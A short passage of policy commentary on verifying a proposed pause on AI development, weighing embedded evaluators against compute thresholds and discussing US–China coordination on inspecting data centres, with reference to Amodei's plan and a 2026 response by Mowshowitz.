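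A waiting period would be harder for an agency to check than a compute threshold, because a model uses the same chips and much the same power whether it is writing software for a customer or code for its developer's next experiment. To tell which it is doing, inspectors would have to read the company's internal records. Embedded evaluators could do this, but at present Anthropic decides whom to admit, and evaluators may not be free to publish the evidence they see, as METR found in November.

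Amodei's plan is least developed on coordination with China, where an international agency would matter most. He wants Washington to seek coordination on safety while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But if the United States does not offer chips in return, China will need another reason to let inspectors into its data centres. The most plausible one is that the same inspectors would enforce the same limits on American companies.
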